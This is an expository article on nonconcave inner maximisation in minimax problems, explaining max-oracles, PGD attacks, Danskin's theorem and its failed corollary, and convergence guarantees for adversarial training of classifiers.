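# Nonconcave inner maximisation in minimax optimisation: what max-oracle methods can and cannot guarantee for adversarial training

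## What is a max-oracle, and where does adversarial training use one?

Minimax optimisation is the study of problems in which one party picks x to keep a cost low while an opponent, or plain uncertainty, picks y to push the same cost up. Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization*, survey where such problems turn up: radio links with a jammer on the channel, fair machine learning, image generators that train against a critic, and the case of interest here, neural networks that have to withstand tampering with their inputs. The general form is

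min over x in X of max over y in Y of f(x,y),

where f is the cost, X holds the choices open to the first party and Y those open to the opponent. For a fixed x, the search for the y in Y that makes f(x,y) largest is the inner maximisation. The value at the top of that search is the worst-case loss,

φ(x) = max over y in Y of f(x,y),

and the outer minimisation tries to lower φ. So this is really the minimisation of a single function, with one catch: finding the value of φ at even one x means solving another optimisation problem first. When f can have several peaks in y, that typically means a global search over the whole of Y, as Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems*, point out.

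### A small example, and the vocabulary

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, use a function simple enough to work through by hand:

f(x,y) = 0.2xy − cos y, with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π.

With x fixed at 1, the curve of f against y has a high hump near y = 3.34, where f is about 1.65, and a low hump near y = −2.94, where f is about 0.39. It also rises slightly at the right-hand edge of y's range, but only to 0.26. Hence φ(1) ≈ 1.65. Repeating this for other values of x shows that φ is lowest at x = 0, where the two humps both have height 1.

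The gradient of f in y is the list of slopes, one for each coordinate of y, and it points in the direction in which f rises fastest. Gradient ascent repeatedly steps in that direction. Here y has one coordinate, so the gradient is the slope 0.2x + sin y. A function is smooth if, for some constant L, its gradients at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them, so the gradient cannot change abruptly.

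A global maximum over Y is a point where the function is at least as high as at every other point of Y, while a local maximum only has to be at least as high as nearby points. A function is concave if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes above the graph, and convex if the line never passes below it. Every local maximum of a concave function is also a global one, so finding any local maximum is enough. A nonconcave function may have local maxima that are not global, as well as flat regions and saddle points, which are level spots where the function rises in one direction and falls in another.

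At a stationary point, no small move within Y increases f to first order. If the point is in the interior of Y, the gradient is zero. If it is on the boundary, the gradient may be nonzero as long as it points out of Y. Every local maximum of a smooth function is stationary, but so are its saddle points and, in the example, the local minimum at y ≈ −0.20.

At x = 1, gradient ascent with small steps from any start to the left of that valley climbs the low hump and stops at 0.39, which is 0.4π (about 1.26) short of the global maximum. This happens for 48% of starts drawn uniformly at random. The slope is zero and the curvature is −0.98 at the top of both humps, so local measurements cannot distinguish the lower peak from the global maximum.

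### The adversarial training problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly in order to make a classifier get it wrong. Adversarial training, the standard defence, puts such inputs into the training process. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimax problem, and researchers still use that formulation. Let x be the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Let a₁, …, aₙ be the training images with correct labels b₁, …, bₙ, and let yᵢ be the perturbation that the attacker adds to image i. The loss ℓ(x; a, b) is large when the network with weights x gives the correct label b a low probability on image a. The problem is then

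min over x of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖yᵢ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 of ℓ(x; aᵢ + yᵢ, bᵢ) ].

The ℓ∞ norm ‖yᵢ‖∞ is the largest absolute change to any coordinate of the image. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software rescales to between 0 and 1, so a radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value in the image independently by up to 8 levels. Such changes are hard to see. This radius is customary for small colour images, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, attaches a note to an entry that used 7.9/255 instead.

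In the general notation, y collects all the perturbations, Y is the set of all y in which every perturbation is within its limit, and f(x,y) is the average loss on the perturbed images. Since each yᵢ affects only its own term, the inner maximisation splits into n separate searches, one per image. (Luo and colleagues study a variant that does not split, because all the inputs share a single perturbation.) Each search is still large. For an image from CIFAR-10, a common test set of 32-by-32 colour pictures, the attacker's set is a box in 3,072 dimensions.

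For a neural network, f is generally nonconvex in x and nonconcave in y, and often not smooth. Cevher (2024) notes in *Mathematics of Data* that common components such as the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, put kinks in the loss. Theorems that assume smoothness therefore describe such networks only approximately, even if local maxima are set aside.

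### How the attack and the training loop work

The usual way to go after the inner maximum is the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. The name is a little unfortunate, since the attack ascends the loss. Starting from a random point in the box, it repeats

yᵢ ← Π( yᵢ + α · sign(∇_y ℓ(x; aᵢ + yᵢ, bᵢ)) ),

where ∇_y is the gradient with respect to the perturbation, α is the step size and Π is projection, meaning a move to the nearest point of the allowed set. For an ℓ∞ box projection is trivial: clip any coordinate above 8/255 back to 8/255, and likewise at −8/255. The sign function throws away the size of each slope and keeps its direction, so every coordinate moves by the full α. This is less crude than it looks. If the loss were exactly linear in the perturbation, then, as Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives, the best perturbation in the box would push every coordinate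 to its limit in the direction of its slope's sign. One such step of full length is the fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack. PGD takes shorter steps and recomputes the slopes after each, because the loss is not linear.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with a radius of 8 pixel levels and a search of 7 steps, each of 2 levels. Each coordinate can therefore move at most 14 levels, but the box is 16 levels wide, so a search that starts at one face cannot reach the opposite one.

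The training loop wraps this attack in ordinary gradient descent:

1. Draw a small batch of training images.
2. Hold the weights x fixed and run PGD on each image to get a perturbation ŷᵢ.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to x at the attacked images aᵢ + ŷᵢ, treating each ŷᵢ as a constant.
4. Move x a small step against the average of these gradients, and go back to the first step.

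Nearly all the extra computation happens in the second step, because each ascent iteration needs a new gradient with respect to the input. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) attributes all of adversarial training's extra computation over ordinary training to this search.

Adversarial training can substantially reduce the error rate under attack. The tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* trains the same small network twice on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a radius of 0.1. Under a PGD attack, the ordinary version misclassifies 71% of test digits and the adversarially trained version 2.8%. Whatever perturbation ŷ an attack returns, f(x,ŷ) can never exceed φ(x), so an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst case. The second network's true worst-case error is therefore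 at least 2.8%, and the experiment gives no upper bound on it.

The justification for the third step of the loop is Danskin's theorem, a classical result about differentiating a maximum. According to the tutorial, the theorem strictly applies only if the search has found the exact maximum.

### Why the order of moves matters

In the training loop, the network's weights stay fixed while the attack runs. This matches the threat, where a developer releases a network and an attacker then studies it and tailors a perturbation to it. Jin and colleagues therefore treat adversarial training as a sequential game, in which the second player sees the first player's move before responding.

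Reversing the order gives max over y of min over x of f(x,y), where the attacker commits first and the network adapts. In data poisoning, for example, the attacker corrupts the training set and the developer then trains on it. Razaviyayn and colleagues write this as a max-min problem.

Moving second, with knowledge of the other side's choice, never hurts, so the max-min value is at most the min-max value. If f is convex in x and concave in y, the two are equal under mild conditions on the sets, by Sion's theorem. Without that structure they generally differ. In the example above, the min-max value is 1. If y has to commit first, x can go to whichever end of its range makes the term 0.2xy negative, so the max-min value is about 0.39. The gap is larger for sin(x + y), also from Jin and colleagues. If both variables can take any real value, whoever moves second can set the sum to anything, so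 the min-max value is 1 and the max-min value is −1.

In adversarial training, a method that ignores the order of minimisation and maximisation may therefore solve a different problem from the developer's. The order also affects what should count as a solution. Jin and colleagues propose the local minimax point, a notion of local optimality that takes this order into account.

### The max-oracle

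In optimisation theory an oracle is a subroutine whose answers the analysis takes for granted. Jin and colleagues define an approximate max-oracle as one that, given any x, returns a point ŷ with

f(x,ŷ) ≥ max over y in Y of f(x,y) − ε.

The oracle guarantees only that the value gap, φ(x) − f(x,ŷ), is at most ε, so ŷ may be far from the true maximiser. Their algorithm, gradient descent with a max-oracle, calls the oracle at the current x, takes a gradient step on x at the returned ŷ, and repeats. This has the same form as the adversarial training loop, with the oracle in place of PGD. For a smooth f with bounded slopes, they prove that the algorithm gets close to nearly stationary points of φ, up to an error that grows with ε.

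The theorem assumes a max-oracle, and PGD is not guaranteed to be one. Papers usually describe PGD as solving the inner problem "approximately", as *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) does, but the word can mean two different things. A max-oracle's guarantee compares ŷ with the best point anywhere in Y, whereas PGD returns a point where the ascent has stalled or run out of steps, which is at best evidence about the slope at ŷ. For smooth functions, the general guarantee for projected gradient methods is convergence to stationary points, and seven steps of fixed size may not reach one.

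In the example at x = 1, gradient ascent from the wrong side of the valley returns a point with a value gap of 1.26, so it meets the oracle's condition only if ε is at least 1.26. At x = 0 the humps are equally high, so the same ascent from the same start meets the condition with ε = 0. In between, the gap is 0.4π|x|. The theorem needs one ε that holds at every x the training visits, so a small gap at some of them is not enough.

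Searching a grid of perturbations for the one with the highest loss is infeasible for images. A grid that comes within half the radius of every point of a 3,072-dimensional box needs at least 2³⁰⁷² points.

*Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains models against a worst-case data distribution, using gradient ascent for the inner problem. Its inner convergence theorem explicitly assumes that each ascent finds a global maximiser, because gradient ascent need not find one. The same concern arises outside classifiers, as in the interpretability method of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which takes three adversarial ascent steps per training batch and continues the same search from one batch to the next. The paper says training might trap this search in a local extremum and make the adversarial loss useless, so for evaluation the method restarts the search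 and gives it more steps.

The convergence theorem assumes a ŷ whose value is near the global maximum, but when gradient ascent on a nonconcave loss stops, we can verify only that it is near a stationary point. What does minimax theory still guarantee under that weaker condition, and what may a developer claim about a network trained that way?

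## What is guaranteed when the oracle finds the global maximum?

Suppose for now that the inner search is a true max-oracle, either exact or with a known error ε. The training loop still has to lower φ, and it does this using the gradient of f with respect to x at the returned y. It is not obvious that this gradient is closely related to the slope of φ, because changing x also changes which y is worst.

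### Danskin's theorem

Danskin's theorem (1966) gives the slope of φ under fairly mild conditions. The set Y must be nonempty and compact, which for a set of perturbations means closed and bounded. The function f must be continuous, and differentiable in x for every y in Y. Its gradient in x, ∇_x f(x,y), must be continuous in x and y jointly. But f need not be convex in x or concave in y, which makes the theorem attractive for neural networks.

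Write Y*(x) for the set of all global maximisers at x. The directional derivative φ′(x; h) is the rate at which φ changes as x starts to move in the direction h. The theorem is that this derivative exists and equals

φ′(x; h) = max over y in Y*(x) of ⟨h, ∇_x f(x,y)⟩,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. If there is only one global maximiser y*, the maximum has a single candidate, φ is differentiable at x, and ∇φ(x) = ∇_x f(x,y*). So with a unique worst perturbation the training loop does compute the gradient of φ. The movement of the worst y drops out because, at the top of a peak, a small shift in y changes f only to second order. (If the peak is on the boundary of Y the argument needs a little more care, but the result is the same.)

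In the example f(x,y) = 0.2xy − cos y, the derivative in x is 0.2y. At x = 0.5 the only global maximiser is y ≈ 3.24, so φ has slope 0.65 there. At x = 0 there are two global maximisers, π and −π, where the derivatives in x are 0.63 and −0.63. As x increases from 0, φ rises at the larger of these two rates, 0.63. As x decreases from 0, the signs of both rates flip, so φ again rises at 0.63. The graph of φ therefore has a V-shaped kink at x = 0.

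### A corollary that fails

Mądry and colleagues drew a corollary from the theorem to justify their training loop. According to the corollary, if ȳ is any global maximiser at x and ∇_x f(x,ȳ) is nonzero, then −∇_x f(x,ȳ) is a descent direction for φ, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers φ. Ties would then be harmless, because any tied maximiser could be used.

The corollary is false. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample, and Cevher, a co-author, teaches a very small one. In it, f(x,y) = xy with y between −1 and 1, so φ(x) = |x|. At x = 0, f is 0 for every y, so every y is a global maximiser. If the oracle returns y = 1, the gradient in x is 1, and a descent step of size η moves x to −η. This raises φ from 0 to η, however small η is.

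The mistake in the original proof is easy to miss. Set h = ∇_x f(x,ȳ). Since ȳ is one of the candidates in Danskin's maximum, φ′(x; h) is at least ⟨h, h⟩ = ‖h‖², which is positive, so φ rises along h. The proof then concludes that φ falls along −h. That inference works for a differentiable function, but directional derivatives are one-sided, and at a kink φ can rise both ways. Applying the formula to −h gives

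φ′(x; −h) = −min over y in Y*(x) of ⟨h, ∇_x f(x,y)⟩.

So −h is a descent direction exactly when the gradient at every global maximiser has a positive inner product with h. If even one tied perturbation has a gradient whose inner product with h is negative, −h is not a descent direction.

One could object that x = 0 is already the minimum of |x|, so no direction could have lowered φ anyway. A version with two coordinates escapes the objection. Let

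f(x,y) = 2x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, with y₁ and y₂ each between −1 and 1.

Then φ(x) = 2|x₁| + |x₂|, with its minimum at the origin. At x = (0, 1) a global maximiser must have y₂ = 1, but y₁ is free. If y₁ = 1, the gradient in x is (2, 1), and a descent step of size η lands at (−2η, 1 − η). There φ = 1 + 3η for η up to 1, and φ is higher still for larger η. The worst-case loss therefore rises at every step size, although reducing x₂ alone would have lowered it.

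Exact ties between global maximisers with different gradients in x are rare in one sense. Under Danskin's conditions, φ is locally Lipschitz (its slopes are bounded near any point), so it is differentiable at almost every x. Wherever φ is differentiable, the loss has the same gradient in x at every global maximiser, so the corollary holds at almost every x. Mądry and colleagues argue similarly that, with ReLU units, the points where the loss has no gradient form a set of measure zero, so training should never hit one.

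That should only partly reassure a developer, for two reasons. First, minimising a maximum lowers the highest peak until another is equally high, so the minimisers of φ tend to sit at ties, as x = 0 does in both one-dimensional examples. Second, near a tie the gradient predicts how φ changes only over a very short distance. With f = xy and x = 0.01, the maximiser is unique and the gradient of φ is correct, but a step of 0.1 takes x to −0.09 and multiplies φ by nine.

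There is some evidence that near-ties are common in networks. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* shows that searches from different random starts on the same image end at clearly separated perturbations, with losses that cluster around one value well above the loss on the unmodified image. These perturbations are not necessarily global maximisers, but several separate ones have similar losses.

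### Danskin's Descent Direction

The repair from Latorre and colleagues is called Danskin's Descent Direction, or DDi, and it starts from the full formula. A good direction has to lower f at every global maximiser at once. So look for the unit vector d that makes

max over y in Y*(x) of ⟨d, ∇_x f(x,y)⟩

as negative as possible. This has a tidy geometric answer. Collect the gradients at all the global maximisers and form their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. The steepest descent direction is opposite to the shortest vector in that hull. If the shortest vector is zero, no descent direction exists and x is a stationary point of φ.

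In the two-coordinate example, the hull at (0, 1) is the segment from (−2, 1) to (2, 1). Its shortest vector is (0, 1), and stepping in the opposite direction lowers φ at rate 1. For φ = |x|, the hull at x = 0 is the interval from −1 to 1, which contains zero, so the method correctly does not move.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts DDi to language models, explains the underlying problem without geometry. A parameter step that makes the model less sensitive to one adversarial example may make it more sensitive to others of the same input.

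In practice nobody can list Y*(x), which may be infinite, so DDi computes many candidate maximisers and combines their gradients. This takes more computation than ordinary adversarial training and relies more heavily on the oracle, which must find a representative collection of global maximisers rather than just one.

On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi was more stable than PGD training and that robustness rose faster early in training. They used networks with smooth activation functions and without BatchNorm, a common layer that rescales internal signals using statistics of the current batch. PGD training still performed better on networks with ReLU and BatchNorm, and they acknowledge that current theory cannot explain this. Cevher's seminar slides include an ablation that puts BatchNorm, ReLU and momentum back in, since the theory covers none of them.

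Cevher, who helped find the counterexample, remarks in the lecture course that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice. This fits the results, because the counterexample removes one justification for adversarial training but does not show that the method needs descent to work.

### Converging without descending

In fact optimisers have long used methods whose steps sometimes go uphill. Start with the convex case. A subgradient of a convex function φ at x is a vector g with

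φ(z) ≥ φ(x) + ⟨g, z − x⟩ for every z,

so it is the slope of a straight line, or plane, that touches the graph at x and lies nowhere above it. At a kink there are many. If f is convex in x for every y, then φ is convex too, and a variant of Danskin's theorem identifies the subgradients of φ at x as the convex hull of the gradients at the global maximisers. In particular, the gradient at any single global maximiser is a valid subgradient, ties or no ties.

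*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) relies on this for robustly fitting a Gaussian distribution. The loss is not convex in the mean μ and covariance Σ, but it becomes convex after a change of variables to Σ⁻¹ and Σ⁻¹μ. One can then differentiate at any maximiser.

A subgradient step may raise φ, but if it is short enough it brings x closer to the minimiser. In the two-coordinate example with η = 0.1, the bad step from (0, 1) to (−0.2, 0.9) raises φ from 1 to 1.3, yet the distance to the origin falls from 1 to 0.92. At the new point the maximiser is unique and the gradient is (−2, 1), so the next step leads to (0, 0.8), where φ = 0.8. The naive method zigzags to the same point that two steps of the same size along DDi's direction would have reached.

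The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so this argument needs a weaker property. A function φ is ℓ-weakly convex if adding (ℓ/2)‖x‖² makes it convex. Such a function can curve downwards only at a bounded rate, and it can have V-shaped kinks but not upside-down ones.

Jin and colleagues use the fact that if f is ℓ-smooth, that is, smooth with constant ℓ, then φ is ℓ-weakly convex. The reason takes three lines:

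1. For each fixed y, smoothness limits how sharply f can curve downwards in x, so f(x,y) + (ℓ/2)‖x‖² is convex in x.
2. The maximum of convex functions is convex.
3. The added term does not contain y, so it comes out of the maximum, which leaves φ(x) + (ℓ/2)‖x‖².

φ is still weakly convex when the objective is not concave in y, even if it has many local maxima of different heights over Y. For ReLU networks, however, there may be no finite ℓ, because multiplying a ReLU's output by a negative weight produces a concave kink, which weak convexity rules out.

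For a weakly convex function the subgradient inequality survives with a quadratic allowance:

φ(z) ≥ φ(x) + ⟨g, z − x⟩ − (ℓ/2)‖z − x‖².

At any global maximiser y* of f(x, ·), the gradient of f with respect to x is a subgradient of φ(x) = max_y f(x, y). Gradient descent with an exact max-oracle is therefore a subgradient method on a weakly convex function, and convergence theory exists for such methods.

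### How to measure progress on a function with kinks

For a smooth function, a small gradient is the usual sign of progress, but this test fails when the function has kinks. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2020) illustrates this with φ(x) = |x|. The slope has size 1 everywhere except at x = 0, so by this test a method that has reached x = 0.000001 looks no better than one at x = 1,000. Only the exact solution, x = 0, has a subgradient smaller than 1 in size.

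The standard remedy is the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of φ. For a parameter λ below 1/ℓ, its value at x is the minimum over z of φ(z) + ‖z − x‖²/(2λ). The second term charges for moving away from x, so the envelope reports the best value of φ within affordable reach. From here on take λ = 1/(2ℓ) and call the envelope M:

M(x) = min over z of [ φ(z) + ℓ‖z − x‖² ].

Let x̂ be the z that achieves this minimum. It is unique, because the quadratic term more than cancels whatever downward curvature φ has. The envelope is differentiable, with gradient

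∇M(x) = 2ℓ(x − x̂).

If this gradient has norm δ, then x is at distance δ/(2ℓ) from x̂, and φ has a subgradient of norm at most δ at x̂. So when the envelope gradient is small, x is close to a nearly stationary point of φ, even if φ is steep at x.

For φ = |x| with ℓ = 1, the envelope M is x² when |x| is at most 1/2, and |x| − 1/4 otherwise. At x = 0.1, the slope of φ is 1, but the slope of M is 0.2 and shrinks steadily as x approaches 0.

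### The convergence theorem, line by line

The theorem by Jin and colleagues concerns gradient descent with a max-oracle. At step t, the oracle returns a yₜ with f(xₜ,yₜ) ≥ φ(xₜ) − ε, and the algorithm moves to xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηgₜ, where gₜ = ∇_x f(xₜ,yₜ). After steps 0 to T, it outputs a point x̄ drawn uniformly at random from x₀, …, x_T.

Suppose that f is ℓ-smooth and L-Lipschitz, the latter meaning that f changes by at most L times the distance moved. Choose a constant γ > 0 and set η = γ/√(T + 1). Then

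E‖∇M(x̄)‖² ≤ 2[M(x₀) − min φ + ℓL²γ²] / (γ√(T + 1)) + 4ℓε,

where E averages over the random choice of output. The first term vanishes as training gets longer and the second does not.

The proof adapts Davis and Drusvyatskiy's analysis of subgradient methods on weakly convex functions. It is short, and it is worth giving in full because it uses the oracle in only one place.

**What the oracle contributes.** Let x̂ₜ be the point that achieves the minimum in M(xₜ). Three inequalities, in order:

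- φ(x̂ₜ) ≥ f(x̂ₜ,yₜ), because φ is the maximum over all y, so it is at least the value at this one.
- f(x̂ₜ,yₜ) ≥ f(xₜ,yₜ) + ⟨gₜ, x̂ₜ − xₜ⟩ − (ℓ/2)‖x̂ₜ − xₜ‖², because f is ℓ-smooth.
- f(xₜ,yₜ) ≥ φ(xₜ) − ε, **by the oracle's guarantee**.

Only the last of these depends on how well the inner search did. Chaining them and rearranging gives

⟨gₜ, x̂ₜ − xₜ⟩ ≤ φ(x̂ₜ) − φ(xₜ) + ε + (ℓ/2)‖x̂ₜ − xₜ‖².

**What one step does to the envelope.** Since M(xₜ₊₁) is a minimum over z, putting z = x̂ₜ can only give something at least as large:

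M(xₜ₊₁) ≤ φ(x̂ₜ) + ℓ‖xₜ₊₁ − x̂ₜ‖².

Substitute xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηgₜ and expand the square. The terms without η add up to M(xₜ), and ‖gₜ‖ is at most L, so

M(xₜ₊₁) ≤ M(xₜ) + 2ηℓ⟨gₜ, x̂ₜ − xₜ⟩ + ℓη²L².

**Why the inner product is negative enough.** The function φ(z) + ℓ‖z − xₜ‖² is ℓ-strongly convex, meaning that it stays convex after one subtracts (ℓ/2)‖z‖². It therefore rises from its minimum at x̂ₜ by at least (ℓ/2) times the squared distance. Comparing its values at z = xₜ and z = x̂ₜ gives

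φ(xₜ) − φ(x̂ₜ) − (ℓ/2)‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² ≥ ℓ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² = ‖∇M(xₜ)‖²/(4ℓ),

where the equality uses the formula for ∇M. Hence ⟨gₜ, x̂ₜ − xₜ⟩ is at most ε − ‖∇M(xₜ)‖²/(4ℓ).

**Putting it together.** Inserting this into the bound for one step yields

M(xₜ₊₁) ≤ M(xₜ) − (η/2)‖∇M(xₜ)‖² + 2ηℓε + ℓη²L².

So each step lowers the envelope in proportion to its squared gradient, up to errors from the oracle and the finite step size. When we sum over all T + 1 steps, the intermediate values of M cancel, leaving M(x₀) minus its final value, which is at least min φ. Dividing by η(T + 1)/2 and substituting the step size gives the theorem.

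The proof does not use Danskin's theorem, so the theorem's requirement of an exact maximum, which *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes, does not apply. The subgradient inequality still holds with ε subtracted. The proof does not need the disputed corollary either. Individual steps may raise φ, but M tends to fall.

The proof also does not use the distance from yₜ to a maximiser. If f = xy and x = 0.001, every y between −1 and 1 gives a value within 0.002 of the maximum, so an oracle with ε = 0.01 may return any of them, even y = −1, the point farthest from the maximiser y = 1. The returned points may also jump across Y from one step to the next. In adversarial training, it is therefore not a problem in itself if attacks end at widely separated perturbations, as long as the loss at each is close to the global maximum.

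The theorem assumes the same gap ε at every step, but its proof also works if each step has its own gap εₜ. The proof uses the oracle's guarantee once per step, so the final bound contains the average of these gaps. If the search misses the maximum by 1.26 at one step in a hundred and is exact otherwise, the average gap is 0.0126. Occasional failures of this size therefore add little to the bound, but missing by the same amount at every step would raise the average to 1.26.

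### The error floor

The oracle's error ε limits how small a gradient the theorem can guarantee. If ℓ = L = 1, the bound on the squared envelope gradient cannot fall below 4ε. For ε = 0.01 this is 0.04, so the theorem guarantees a gradient norm of only 0.2, however long training runs. A gradient norm of 0.2 means that x is within 0.1 of a point where φ has a subgradient of norm at most 0.2.

Because of the square root, halving the guaranteed norm to 0.1 requires an oracle four times as accurate (ε = 0.0025), even with unlimited training. To estimate the training time, suppose that M(x₀) − min φ is also 1. The best choice is then γ = 1, which makes the first term 4/√(T + 1). Reducing that term to 0.04, the size of the floor at ε = 0.01, takes 10,000 steps.

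At the other end the bound becomes empty. Since f changes by at most L per unit of distance, so does φ, and the gradient of the envelope can never exceed L in norm. Once 4ℓε reaches L², that is, once

ε ≥ L²/(4ℓ) = 0.25,

the guarantee holds for every x, including weights that nobody has trained.

One might hope that the floor is an artefact of a loose proof. It is not. Let Y contain just two perturbations, A and B, with these losses near x = 0 (add a constant if negative losses look odd):

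f(x,A) = −0.01 − x²/2 and f(x,B) = 0.1x − x²/2.

Further out, both curves can bend upwards so that φ has a minimum. At x = 0, perturbation B is worse than A by 0.01, but an oracle with ε = 0.01 may still return A every time. The gradient in x at A is zero, so the algorithm never leaves x = 0, even though φ has slope 0.1 there and moving left would lower it. The minimum defining M(0) is at x̂ = −0.1, which gives an envelope gradient of exactly 0.2. An oracle that meets its specification can therefore keep the algorithm at the floor forever.

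Even with a perfect oracle, the theorem guarantees only a nearly stationary point of φ, where the value of φ may still be high. A stationary point can be a poor local minimum or a plateau, so Lin and colleagues overstate the result when they remark that any stationary point of φ corresponds to a robust classifier with better classification error. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting the same class for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks gave accurate classifiers. This shows that training on attacked images can produce a useless classifier, though not that those weights were stationary points of φ.

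### When gradient ascent can supply the oracle

Everything so far assumes that we have the oracle. In one well-understood case, plain gradient ascent provides one with little computation. Suppose f is μ-strongly concave in y, meaning that f(x,y) + (μ/2)‖y‖² is still concave in y for some μ > 0. Then f(x,·) has a single maximiser and curves downward everywhere, with curvature at least μ.

The maximiser is unique, so Danskin's theorem makes φ differentiable at every x, and the disputed corollary becomes true. The gradient of φ can then replace the Moreau envelope as the measure of progress. Gradient ascent from any start in Y shrinks the distance to the maximiser by a constant factor per step, so it gets within ε of the maximum value in about κ log(1/ε) steps. Here κ = ℓ/μ is the condition number, which is large when the inner objective is much flatter in some directions than in others.

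GDmax runs ascent nearly to the maximum before each step on x. Lin and colleagues list it as needing on the order of κ²/δ² gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, to reach a point where the gradient of φ has norm at most δ. Roughly, this is because the gradient of φ may change about κ times as fast as that of f, so gradient descent on φ needs on the order of κ/δ² steps, and each step requires about κ ascent steps, times a logarithmic factor.

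Lin and colleagues then show that the inner loop is unnecessary. In their version of gradient descent ascent, x and y each take one step per round, with a smaller step size for x. The current y may start far from the maximiser, so an individual step on x is not guaranteed to be a good one. Their analysis shows that the maximiser moves slowly enough as x changes for y to keep up with it. The number of gradient evaluations is again of order κ²/δ², without the logarithmic factor.

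If f is concave in y but not strongly concave, several values of y may attain the maximum. φ can then have kinks, so we need the envelope again. Gradient ascent can still reach a global maximum, but the bound for both methods worsens to order 1/δ⁶. Halving δ then multiplies the bound by 64, compared with 4 under strong concavity.

| Shape of f in y | Is φ differentiable? | GDmax | One step each |
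|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | Yes | κ²/δ², times logarithms | κ²/δ² |
| Concave | Not always | 1/δ⁶ | 1/δ⁶ |

These bounds are for exact gradients. When gradients are estimated from random batches of data, as in network training, Lin and colleagues give bounds of κ³/δ⁴ for the strongly concave case and 1/δ⁸ for the concave case. GDmax again has extra logarithmic factors in the strongly concave case.

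Lin and colleagues cite robust neural networks as a typical application of the concave theory. This is doubtful for perturbations of a network's input, since the loss is generally nonconcave in them. The proof above would still work if someone could bound the value gap at ŷ, the point where the ascent stops. But without concavity or another structural assumption that can replace it, gradient ascent guarantees only a small first-order gap at ŷ. This limits how fast f can increase from ŷ to first order, but doesn't bound how high f is elsewhere in Y.

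## What can gradient ascent certify about the point it returns?

Once gradient ascent has stopped at a point ŷ, one more gradient is enough to test how nearly stationary ŷ is. The first-order gap is

c(ŷ) = max over y in Y of ⟨∇_y f(x,ŷ), y − ŷ⟩.

If we replace f(x,·) by its tangent plane at ŷ, the gap c(ŷ) is the most we can gain by moving from ŷ to any point of Y. Staying at ŷ gains nothing, so c(ŷ) is never negative. For a convex set Y, such as a box, it is zero exactly when ŷ is stationary.

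For a box the maximum has a closed form. Let r be the half-width of the box, δ the returned perturbation and g the gradient there. The plane is highest at the corner where every coordinate has gone to its limit in the direction of its slope, so

c = r‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ, g⟩,

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. A coordinate with slope gⱼ adds nothing if it is already at the limit its slope points to, r|gⱼ| if it is in the middle, and 2r|gⱼ| if it is at the opposite limit. Computing c takes about as much work as one PGD step.

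Gradient methods can also reach a small gap fairly quickly. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) recall in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* that projected gradient methods find an ε-stationary point of a smooth function on a bounded convex set within O(1/ε²) gradient evaluations. Their stationarity condition for the maximising player is c(ŷ) ≤ ε. The guarantee does not quite carry over to the PGD attack, because its sign steps have a fixed length and can jump back and forth across a peak inside the box.

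### With concavity, the test is enough

If f is concave in y, its graph never rises above the tangent plane:

f(x,y) ≤ f(x,ŷ) + ⟨∇_y f(x,ŷ), y − ŷ⟩ for every y in Y.

Taking the maximum over y on both sides gives

φ(x) − f(x,ŷ) ≤ c(ŷ).

So the value gap is at most the first-order gap. A search that returns a point with c = 0.01 meets the definition of a max-oracle with ε = 0.01, so the convergence theorem for max-oracles applies even if the true maximum is unknown. But the first inequality has to hold at every y in Y, including the points farthest from ŷ, which the search may never have visited.

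### Without concavity, it can miss everything

Let x and y lie between −1 and 1, and let

f(x,y) = max(xy, 0)².

This is the squared error of a ReLU network with one weight x, one input y and a target output of 0. The worst y has absolute value 1 and the same sign as x, so φ(x) = x² and the best weight is 0.

Suppose x = 1 and the ascent starts at y = 0. The slope in y, 2x·max(xy, 0), is 0 there, so the ascent returns ŷ = 0 with c = 0. The loss is 0 at ŷ and 1 at y = 1, so the value gap is 1, the whole range of the loss. The outer step uses the slope in x, 2y·max(xy, 0), which is also 0 at ŷ, so training leaves the weight unchanged even though φ has slope 2 at x = 1. The loss, both gradients and the first-order gap are all zero, as they would be if the network were perfectly robust.

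Every y from −1 to 0 gives the same readings, so half of all random starts fail. A start anywhere above 0 climbs to y = 1, so restarting the search would help here. Squaring the ReLU removes its kink and makes f smooth on the whole square, with constant 6, so the kink does not cause the failure.

### What smoothness alone gives

Smoothness does limit how far f can rise above its tangent plane. If f is ℓ-smooth in y, then

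f(x,y) ≤ f(x,ŷ) + ⟨∇_y f(x,ŷ), y − ŷ⟩ + (ℓ/2)‖y − ŷ‖².

Let D be the diameter of Y, the greatest distance between any two of its points. Maximising over y gives

φ(x) − f(x,ŷ) ≤ c(ŷ) + ℓD²/2.

This needs no concavity, but the second term stays the same however long the ascent runs.

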